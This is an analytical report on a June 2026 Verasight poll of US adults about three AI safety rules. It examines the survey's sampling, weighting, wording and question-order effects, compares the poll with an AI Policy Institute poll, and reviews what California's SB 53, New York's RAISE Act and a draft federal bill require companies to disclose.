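# Public support for mandatory AI safety disclosure and federal oversight in Verasight's June 2026 poll

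## The survey, its three policy questions and the month it was taken

In June 2026 the American survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether they supported three rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The first, safety-test disclosure, would require AI companies to publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour in their models. The second, independent review, would require evaluators from outside the company to examine a system before its release. The third, blocking authority, would give the federal government the legal power to stop a release. Disclosure and independent review each had 89% support, and blocking authority had 81%. The disclosure and review questions covered only companies' most powerful systems. These are roughly what specialists call frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing used in training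 and the size of the company.

How much weight these figures can bear depends first on who answered and on what exactly they read.

### Who answered

Verasight, a firm founded by academic researchers, sells surveys to academics, news organisations and companies, and recruits its own respondents. Its chief data scientist, Peter Enns, is a professor of government at Cornell University. The firm had already polled 2,840 registered voters on AI rules in April for its *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026). The method notes to its web page of June results, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), say that Verasight sponsored the survey itself, so no AI company or campaign group commissioned it. But Verasight uses its published polls to advertise its services, which gives it some reason to prefer striking results.

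Fieldwork ran on 18 and 19 June. Verasight sent email invitations to members of its standing panel, which the firm says has more than 200,000 people. Members had joined in one of three ways: through contact at a randomly chosen postal address, through a text message to a randomly chosen person, or through what the firm calls dynamic online targeting. Castle, Enns and colleagues describe the online method, which Verasight also used in a taxpayer survey for the Internal Revenue Service, in *Novel sampling methodology combining probability sampling with online recruitment*. The firm invites people on social media and search sites, choosing them by location, by the age, sex and education they gave when they registered, and by predictions from their online behaviour. As replies come in, it targets groups that are still missing.

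Members confirm their identity by text message from a phone on a major US carrier, and they earn points redeemable for money or gift cards. Verasight drops people who fail attention checks, rush, or give the same answer all the way down a list. Pew Research Center (2026) studied bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. It found that removing them from opt-in samples lowered error on most measures, but it found no sure way to catch them all.

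The mix of routes matters because pollsters classify samples by how people get into them. AAPOR (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, describes a probability sample as one drawn at random from a list covering all or almost all of the population, such as residential addresses. A probability panel is a standing pool of respondents recruited that way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often joined after seeing an invitation online, and nobody can calculate any given adult's chance of being in it.

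Verasight's *Better data starts with better recruitment* describes the firm's recruitment as a combination of probability and non-probability sampling, but elsewhere the firm classes its panel as non-probability. The non-probability label is safer because some members joined through targeted online invitations, which makes the chances of selection for the whole pool unknown, however carefully the firm drew the rest.

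### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight it, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If people without a degree made up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample, each of them would count as 1.2 people. Verasight weighted the June sample on nine characteristics. It took its targets for age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status from the government's Current Population Survey for May 2026. For party loyalty it used a three-year average from Pew's benchmark surveys, and it also matched the sample to the 2024 vote. The survey's toplines are the weighted percentages of the whole sample that gave each answer.

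Weighting can correct a sample only for the characteristics it uses, and it can also make estimates less accurate. Enns and Marshall (2026) give an example in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*. Suppose less educated people seldom answer a political survey, and the few who do are unusually interested in politics. Giving those few more weight makes the public look more interested in politics than it is. The same could happen in a poll about AI, because none of Verasight's nine characteristics captures how much a person knows or cares about the technology, and people who join an online panel may well differ from the rest of the public on that.

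The reported margin of error is plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. A margin of error is the distance by which the luck of random selection alone might move a result; by convention, about 95 of every 100 random samples would land within it of the true figure. For a result near 50%, in a simple random sample of n people, the formula is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

which gives 2.4 points for 1,690 people. Verasight's figure is larger because weighting makes results less stable. The factor by which weighting raises the variance is the design effect, and here it comes to about 1.4, the square of 2.8 divided by 2.4. Put differently, the weighted sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,200. The margin also narrows as a result moves away from 50%. On the same assumptions it is about 1.8 points for a figure of 89% and 2.2 points for one of 81%.

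All of this arithmetic assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel lacks. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows pollsters who use non-probability samples to publish a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the underlying model in detail, including how they checked its assumptions. Verasight's statement that it used the classical random-sampling formula and allowed for the design effect falls well short of this. Langer (2026), a pollster critical of opt-in surveys, reminded AAPOR's May conference that the association's guidance had called a sampling margin for an opt-in sample misleading.

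In 2023, Pew Research Center compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks and found that the opt-in samples' average error was twice as large. Verasight disputes what this shows about opt-in samples. Enns and Marshall object that all three relied on simple quotas and that two came from marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. Enns, Goranson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4,047 Verasight respondents, and the firm reports that its panel did better than every opt-in sample in Pew's study. That claim does not extend to Pew's probability panels, and it comes from the firm's evaluation of its own panel.

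Enns and Marshall make a stronger argument about the weaknesses of probability surveys. Response rates in the most rigorous ones now range from about 1.6% to 3.4%, so they also depend on the few people willing to answer. In 355 polls from the last two months of the 2020 presidential race, probability samples were off by 6 points on average, more than other samples. In 2024, probability samples were more accurate by 0.9 points, but other samples were more accurate among pollsters with good records of transparency. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, but low response rates are a problem for all pollsters.

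The dispute matters little for the three policy questions. The 2.8-point margin of error is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out any error from who joins the panel. But even if the poll overstated support by ten points, more than seven in ten adults would still support each rule. Comparing the separate margins also understates the reliability of the gap between 89% and 81%, because the same people answered all three questions and an unrepresentative sample would tend to move the answers together. The sample could mislead on small differences, such as two or three points between the parties.

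### What they read

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) used one question for all three rules: "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?"

- The disclosure item began "Requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" and limited the duty to tests "for their most powerful AI systems".
- The review item began "Requiring AI companies to have their most powerful AI systems reviewed", and it specified both the reviewers ("by independent, third-party evaluators") and the moment ("before deployment").
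- The blocking item was "giving the federal government the authority to block the release of an AI system", on the condition "if it is found to pose a risk".

Respondents could choose "strongly support", "support", "oppose" or "strongly oppose"; there was no "not sure".

| Rule | Total support | Of which "strongly support" | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-test disclosure | 89% | 55% | 11% |
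| Independent review before release | 89% | 53% | 12% |
| Federal blocking authority | 81% | 45% | 19% |

Only the question about blocking authority mentions the federal government. The other two describe requirements on companies without specifying who would impose them, so a respondent who wanted California to do it, or who had given no thought to the matter, could support them as easily as one who wanted an act of Congress. In HRD's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, Verasight's chief executive, Ben Leff, spoke of an "undeniable desire" in both parties for federal oversight. Of the three results, only the 81% support for blocking authority is evidence of a desire for federal oversight in particular. The 89% support for each of the other two rules shows that people want the companies checked, but doesn't show who they want to do it.

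The disclosure and review questions apply to the "most powerful" systems, while the blocking question covers any AI system. The blocking question also leaves respondents to decide how serious a risk must be and who would determine that a system poses one.

The question about the three rules was the eighth of 17. Respondents had already reported which AI tools they knew and used, reacted to nine general statements about AI, and rated their anxiety and their excitement about it in six areas each, so they had spent some minutes thinking about both its drawbacks and its benefits. The ninth question listed specific dangers, including biological weapons and systems that humans can no longer shut down, and the tenth was about the motives of AI companies that propose regulations. Because these two questions came later, they could not have affected the answers about the three rules.

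### How the results came out

Verasight's own report, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), appeared on 29 June and led with the agreement between Democrats and Republicans on regulation. Wider press coverage came two weeks later and focused on a different survey question, about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies hand half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Among respondents who read a version without the senator's name, 69% were in favour. The Next Web's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reported that figure on 12 July without mentioning the three safety rules. HRD also led with the fund that day, as did TechRadar's *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’* on 13 July and Diamant's *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) on 14 July. Verasight dated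 its data page on the safety rules 13 July.

HRD and TechRadar both described the 89% as support for publishing the results of "all internal safety testing", a broader rule than the one respondents judged. The question did not include the words "all" or "internal", and it covered only the most powerful systems.

Verasight's pages differ on two points. The source line of the 29 June report gives the field dates as "June 18 - 29", while the questionnaire and the data page give 18 to 19 June. The shorter period is almost certainly right, since the longer one would mean fieldwork ended on the day Verasight published its analysis. Total support for blocking authority is 81% in the report and the questionnaire but 80% on the data page, where 45% strongly support the rule and 36% support it. Rounding explains the difference, because those two rounded figures add up to 81, while an exact total just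 under 80.5 would round to 80. Rounding also explains why support for and opposition to independent review add up to 101% in the table. The data page puts that opposition at 11%.

### June 2026

The survey began on 18 June 2026, during a busy month for AI policy. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. On 12 June his administration ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced systems, a step that Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called unprecedented. Verasight says the dispute between Anthropic and the government prompted the survey.

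On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a law requiring developers of frontier models to test them, publish a summary of the results and engage at least one independent evaluator. The government would gain the power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

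Verasight's three items closely follow these parts, in the same order. The survey's next question asks what worries people about AI, and four of its six entries correspond to the four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's framework: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. The survey and the framework both use hospitals and the power grid as examples. A later question asks whether people trust Anthropic or the US government more to judge a model's safety.

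Verasight may have written its questions from the framework, but its report doesn't say so. It mentions only that AI companies "such as Anthropic" had recommended regulations. Two of the three ideas, disclosure and review, were also widely discussed that month. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, proposed a blueprint for a federal law in June that included transparency reports and third-party audits, according to a critical review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed mandatory independent audits of frontier developers, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reported. The blocking item and the list of four risks are therefore better evidence of a link to the framework than the disclosure and review questions.

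The three items didn't tell respondents that an AI company had proposed such rules, so even if Anthropic's framework was the model, respondents were not judging it. Anthropic would also limit its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Its outside evaluator would publish a review of the company's own evaluations and risk reports, whereas in Verasight's item outsiders review the system itself before deployment. Anthropic would let the government act only against a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of the power, while the survey item required only "a risk". A person could support all three of Verasight's items and find Anthropic's version too weak, or support blocking authority in the survey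 while imagining a much smaller danger than Anthropic meant.

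## What an answer of "support" measures

Verasight offered no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion on a rule had to take a side. Each item also presented a single policy with no argument against it, and came after several minutes of other questions about AI. Survey researchers have tested all of these features in experiments, and the effects differ considerably in size and direction.

### No "not sure"

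Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 members of an American online panel about eight policies, from abortion to the estate tax. A random half were also offered "don't know" as an answer, and they chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The other half could also skip questions, but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it, so results from a poll that offers "don't know" can't be compared directly with results from one that doesn't.

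The balance between supporters and opponents changed far less. Among people who gave an opinion, it moved by three points at most and by about one point on average, which could easily be chance. It moved more among those who knew little about politics, by as much as ten points on the estate tax.

Pollsters disagree about whether leaving out a "don't know" option is a fault. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments to examine the concern that offering the option lets people avoid the work of reporting opinions they really have. Many survey organisations now omit it because of that concern. But Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people felt surer of their answers when "don't know" was available, as one would expect if some people who would otherwise have guessed chose it instead.

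Many of Verasight's respondents said they were unsure when a question gave them that option. On three later questions, 33% chose it when asked about AI companies' motives, 56% when asked whom to trust on one model's safety, and 35% when asked who should have the final say. Those questions were probably harder than the policy items. The 56% said they weren't familiar enough with "the situation", meaning a particular dispute between Anthropic and the government, and people can have a view on whether companies should publish test results without following that dispute. The three percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many people were unsure about the policy items, but some almost certainly were.

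If 35% of respondents had answered "not sure" on safety-test disclosure and the rest had divided as the whole sample did, support would be 58% and opposition 7%. With the same share unsure about blocking authority, support would be 53% and opposition 12%. If the unsure respondents had all been counted as supporters in the poll, removing them would leave support at 54% for disclosure and 46% for blocking authority, with 11% and 19% opposed. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one on either rule, but "nine in ten Americans" would overstate support.

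Only 11% of the sample opposed disclosure, which also limits how many people can have answered at random. Half of those choosing randomly between support and opposition would have opposed it, so such people can have made up at most 22% of the sample. If a third of the sample was unsure, as on the question about motives, then at least two-thirds of those people must have supported disclosure.

### The pull towards yes

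Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with or support whatever statement is presented, could lead unsure people to answer in favour. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They wrote each question in two versions with opposite meanings. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he had not. Without acquiescence, both versions should give the same estimate of the share of people who believe he did. The two estimates differed on most questions, and some of the original wordings overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

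An error of that size is unlikely in Verasight's poll. Hill and Roberts used agree-or-disagree and true-or-false questions about rumours and obscure facts, which many people have no basis for judging, whereas Verasight asked about support or opposition. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that acquiescence is weaker when people fill in a survey themselves, as Verasight's respondents did, than when an interviewer is present. It also reports that acquiescence is more common among less educated and less informed people, who may well be the ones with no settled view on AI testing.

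Verasight could have measured the effect by giving half the sample a reversed item, such as letting AI companies keep their safety-test results private. If 89% supported the original and a hypothetical 21% supported the reverse, the second group's answers would imply 79% support for disclosure, and the best estimate would be the midpoint, 84%. This is essentially the correction Hill and Roberts propose, and it works only if the bias towards yes is equally strong in both versions.

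In an earlier question, respondents agreed or disagreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers are some evidence that they didn't simply agree with every statement put to them. Agreement ranged from 73% for the statement that AI threatens human connection to 41% for the statement that it has a positive impact on society, so most people were willing to disagree with something. Strong support is also better evidence of people's views than total support, because someone who goes along with a proposal out of politeness or haste has little reason to pick the most emphatic answer. More than half of the sample strongly supported disclosure and independent review, and 45% strongly supported blocking authority.

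### Costs and opposing arguments

None of the three items mentioned a drawback, and mentioning one can lower support. Pew's guide gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq and 25% opposed it. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% against.

Few costs of an AI rule are as vivid as thousands of dead soldiers, so it would be a mistake to take 25 points off Verasight's figures. But the example shows that people don't necessarily think of a cost when the question doesn't mention one. Someone who supports review before release may have imagined a review lasting a week or a year, or may not have thought about delay at all.

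Hearing opposing arguments doesn't always reduce support by much. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing, then arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from both sides had checked the text. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before being used for decisions in areas such as healthcare, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and at the end 79% backed the test.

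That is the best evidence that people still support checking AI after hearing the objections presented fairly. But it concerns a different kind of rule, one aimed at discrimination and security flaws in everyday decision-making rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. Respondents who weigh arguments in a survey for half an hour or less are also in a different position from voters who have seen the opposing side's advertising campaign.

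### What came earlier in the questionnaire

Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing something to mind. In a December 2008 experiment described in Pew's guide, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just rated President George W. Bush's performance. Support for a policy can also shift. In 2003, 37% favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples, but 45% did so after first answering a question about same-sex marriage. The Journalist's Resource, a research site for reporters, says people were less likely to support affirmative action programmes for women if they had first considered programmes for racial minorities.

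Before asking about the three rules, Verasight asked respondents how they felt about AI. About two-thirds reported at least some anxiety about its effects on privacy and the authenticity of information, and 61% were at least somewhat excited about its benefits for scientific research. Answering the anxiety questions might have raised support for regulation, and answering the excitement questions might have lowered it. Because everyone answered both sets first, the results can't show whether either effect occurred or which was stronger.

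Respondents' answers about one rule may also have affected their answers about the others. Pew distinguishes assimilation, where neighbouring questions draw answers closer together, from contrast, where they push them apart. In November 2008, 66% of Americans wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama, compared with 81% of those first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Respondents who had supported disclosure and independent review may likewise have supported blocking authority to be consistent, or the two milder rules could have made blocking authority look drastic. Asking half the sample about blocking authority first would have shown whether either effect occurred.

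### Ticking policies from a list

Policies get much lower numbers when people pick from a list than when they answer a separate question about each one. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 other adults, conducted from 3 to 8 June, two weeks before the safety poll, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents could tick any of seven things they would ask state or federal policymakers to do about AI. The most popular, taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, got 39.9%. Free retraining got 37.3%, easier unemployment benefits 36.3%, an end to tax breaks for data centres 35.9%, student-loan changes 24.5%, and a ban on AI 17.7%.

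None of the three safety rules was on the list, so the gap between 39.9% and 89% partly reflects different policies. But Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, found that question format also affects the answers. In an experiment, they asked 4,581 members of Pew's panel about misfortunes such as losing a job, either in a tick-list or with a separate yes-or-no question for each. The share reporting a misfortune was 8 points higher on average with separate questions, and 16 points higher for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman. In an earlier experiment on personal traits, 78% said yes when asked separately whether honour and duty were their core values, while 44% ticked the same statement in a list.

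For the misfortunes, Lau and Kennedy regard the higher figures as more accurate, because people have little reason to invent a bankruptcy and may stop after ticking a few items in a long list. This reasoning is weaker for opinions about policy, because separate questions also leave more room for people's tendency to agree whatever the question. A tick in Verasight's list is probably closer to a priority that a person would raise with a politician, while an answer of "support" is closer to acceptance. Format had almost no effect on the ranking of items in the misfortunes experiment, which is a reason to trust the order of Verasight's results more than the exact percentages.

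In the tick-list survey, 8.7% chose "do nothing", close to the 11% who opposed disclosure in the later poll. Few people in either Verasight survey wanted the government to leave AI alone, but the tick-list results don't suggest that nine in ten would ask for any single remedy.

### The AI Policy Institute's poll

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about similar rules on 10 and 11 June, a week before Verasight's fieldwork (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Its questions included the opposing arguments and offered "not sure" as an answer. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels through Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents, and weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It kept people who failed attention checks but gave them less weight. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

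The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the outcome. It describes itself as an independent research organisation, but in an appeal for donations it credited its polling with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously, and it listed a newspaper article calling for guardrails on superintelligence among its team's work. It also wrote and ran the survey itself, but it published every question in full. It reports that the polling firm YouGov got closely similar results in 2023 when it repeated a set of the institute's questions. That is reassuring about the panels, but it doesn't test the wording, because YouGov kept it the same.

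The poll had eight questions on federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices between two stated policies, and three asked for support or opposition after summarizing each side's case. The last column below excludes respondents who were unsure.

| What the question put to voters | Format | For oversight | Against | Not sure | For, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required guardrails, or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
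| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
| Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |
| Required government review, or voluntary | Forced choice | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | Forced choice | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
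| A formal review process before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |

A majority favored oversight on all eight questions, by at least about five to two. But support ranged from 59% to 78%, even though the same voters answered every question over the same two days. The institute says most of its policy questions paired each option "against its strongest objection". That is a fair description of some, but the question that reached 78% contains no objection to guardrails. It mentions biological weapons and AI escaping human control, and the only alternative it offers is no regulation of AI systems at all.

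Support in a forced choice also depends on the alternative. When the institute asked respondents to choose between a ban on new local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

The three support-or-oppose questions are the closest to Verasight's. Among the 84% who took a side on mandatory testing before release, about 85% (71 ÷ 84) were in favour, close to Verasight's 89%. The same calculation gives 77% (65 ÷ 84) for the formal review process and 72% (59 ÷ 82) for government testing. Excluding the unsure therefore removes about 14 of the 18 points between support for mandatory testing and Verasight's figure. It removes only half the gap for the review process (12 of 24 points) and less than half for government testing (13 of 30).

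This calculation assumes that the unsure, if pressed, would have split like everyone else. That is reasonable given the one-point average shift Elkjær and Wlezien measured, though they asked about other policies and didn't include arguments for and against in the question. If the unsure had instead divided evenly, support would be 79%, 73% and 68%.

The polls also differ in other ways. The institute polled likely voters and Verasight polled all adults. Verasight asked about review by independent evaluators, while the institute asked about tests by the companies, a process under consideration at the White House, and tests by government experts. All three of the institute's questions included an opposing argument, about slower innovation and too much government control, and Verasight's included none. It isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes to the results.

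Question order may also have affected the results. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full list of questions and results, shows government testing and the formal review process as the first two policy questions. Mandatory testing comes 19 questions after the formal review process. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already read about bioweapons, loss of control and an "off switch" before they reached mandatory testing. This may have influenced their answers to that question, which produced the figure closest to Verasight's.

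The institute got its highest figures when it asked voters to agree or disagree with statements. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems got 86%, action by Congress on the risk of losing control got 84%, and a ban on building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it got 82%. An off switch may be more popular than a review process, but these statements, like Verasight's items, presented only one side. The one about Congress also opened with the claim that there was "a serious risk", so voters couldn't agree that Congress should act without also accepting that claim.

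### Sampling error and the gap between the parties

Wording effects of 10 or 20 points are far larger than Verasight's 2.8-point margin of error. The margin matters for smaller comparisons, above all between Democrats and Republicans. It implies a design effect of 1.38, which means the weighted sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,225 people.

Verasight reported that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported disclosure. Assume that each party made up a third of the sample, or about 560 people. Dividing by the design effect leaves an effective 406 in each. The margin for a difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both:

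1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 406 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 406)

The two-point gap between the parties on disclosure has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from Republicans ahead by about 2 points to Democrats ahead by about 6. The gap on blocking authority (83% and 80%) is also within its margin of 5.3 points, and the gap on independent review (91% and 87%) is narrowly within its own. Verasight would have needed about 2,600 respondents in each party for a two-point gap on disclosure to exceed the margin of error. Any difference between the parties on disclosure is small compared with the majority in both.

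Verasight tested one wording effect itself, in a split-sample experiment on the proposed public fund for AI companies' stock. Of the 849 people whose question mentioned "a Senator", 69% supported the fund, compared with 64% of the 841 whose question named Bernie Sanders. Assuming the same design effect, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about 5.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

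These margins leave out any error from who joins the panel, which a larger sample wouldn't reduce. Statisticians combine this error with random sampling error by squaring each, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the panel overstated support for disclosure by five points, the typical total error would be about 5.1 points with Verasight's sample and 5.0 with one four times as large. A larger sample wouldn't reduce errors from wording either, because all 1,690 people read the same three items, and any phrase that nudged them all in one direction would do the same to additional respondents.

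## Making companies publish their safety-test results

In Verasight's poll, 54.8% of respondents strongly supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and another 34.4% supported it. Of the rest, 7.9% were opposed and 2.9% strongly opposed, so strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about 19 to one. Support was nearly the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%) but varied more by age.

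| Age | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47% | 36% | 15% | 2% |
| 30–49 | 52% | 36% | 8% | 5% |
| 50–64 | 57% | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| 65 and over | 63% | 33% | 3% | 1% |

If the youngest and oldest age groups each made up a fifth of the sample, the 16-point gap in strong support between them would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The differences of five or six points between neighbouring age groups are too small to mean much on their own.

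Fear of severe harm fits the pattern better than distrust of the companies does. The share who were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons rose from 34% of the youngest group to 59% of the oldest, while concern about job losses barely changed with age. Older people weren't simply more inclined to pick the strongest answer, since 34% of them strongly agreed that AI threatens human connection, compared with 36% of those under 30. Distrust doesn't explain the pattern because it was highest among young adults. Among those under 30, 53% said the industry's own proposals for regulation mainly serve the companies, compared with 39% of those 65 and over. Still, a match across four age groups is weak evidence about why any individual supported the rule.

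### Polls on other kinds of disclosure

The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight, but none about whether companies should publish their safety-test results. Two other surveys asked about transparency in AI, but about other kinds of information.

The University of Maryland's 2025 survey found that 74% favoured requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI used for decisions about people. Republicans (77%) and Democrats (76%) again agreed, and overall support had risen only slightly from 72% in 2024. The rule had this support even though a majority found it a convincing argument that it would be government over-reach and would violate companies' right to privacy.

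The other survey, Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), polled 1,000 adults in May. It found that 73.7% thought election campaigns should always have to disclose their use of AI to write or generate messages.

The two surveys suggest that people like disclosure even when the subject is far from catastrophic, but neither result can confirm the 89%. Making a company tell a regulator how it trained a hiring program is a much smaller demand than making it tell the public what a frontier model can do, and labelling a campaign message involves no dangerous information.

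### What counts as a test result

A company might test a model's safety by having it attack a simulated computer network or by checking whether it tries to evade monitoring.

AI companies produce several other documents that are easy to confuse with test results. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models, which findings would cause concern and how the company would respond. A company can publish one before it has tested anything. A company sends an incident report to a regulator after something has gone wrong, and the public may never see it. A company issues a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, limits and behaviour. Test results usually appear in system cards, but a company that issues one voluntarily can decide what to include.

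The requirement in Verasight's item would take at least part of that decision away from companies. How much is unclear, because the item didn't specify which tests count, who designs them, how much detail a company must give or what it may withhold. It also didn't address timing, or whether the rule covers a powerful model that a company uses internally but never sells. Supporters could have pictured anything from a one-line notice that a model had passed to hundreds of pages of data.

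### What laws and proposals require

Lawmakers have had to fill those gaps. Two state laws, a draft federal bill and Anthropic's proposal all require companies to publish some information about their test results, but none requires them to publish the full results.

| Rule | Who must publish results | What they must publish | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | At or before release |
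| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | At or before release |
| Great American AI Act (House discussion draft) | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million | "Information relating to" each assessment and its results | At or before release |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Developers with AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | Summaries of test methods and results | With major releases, plus a risk report every six months |

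California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. The assessments concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The duty would not normally cover a test for racial bias or bad medical advice, though a respondent might well have had such a test in mind.

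The company designs the tests. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework and summarise the assessments it made under that framework. It can satisfy the law by putting the summaries in a system card, so California has in effect made one part of a voluntary document compulsory. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, describes the duty as publishing "the results" of assessments, but the law requires only summaries of them, which can be short. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need only publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

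A company may also black out what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original for five years. Companies must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those reports and assessments of models in internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to remove those assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish its test results.

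Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, under which companies make similar disclosures directly to regulators. Companies can show regulators more without risking a leak to competitors or terrorists, but outside researchers then learn nothing. Verasight's item specified public disclosure, so its 89% is evidence for the Californian approach in that respect.

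New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a more demanding bill. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The record-keeping rule did not require developers to publish the results, but it would have let an investigator check a company's summary against the records.

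The legislature then rewrote the law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one whose transparency section has no such record-keeping duty. The new article follows SB 53 almost word for word on test results. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and also exempts those reports from public-records law. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million. New York may still require more, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier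 AI Models*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would cover smaller companies and could impose harsher penalties on them. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that published its report a month late could owe about $30 million. But the phrase "information relating to" the results is vague. A court could read it as requiring more than a summary, or a company could treat a few sentences as enough. The draft also forbids only knowingly false statements by developers, whereas the state laws forbid any materially false or misleading statement unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

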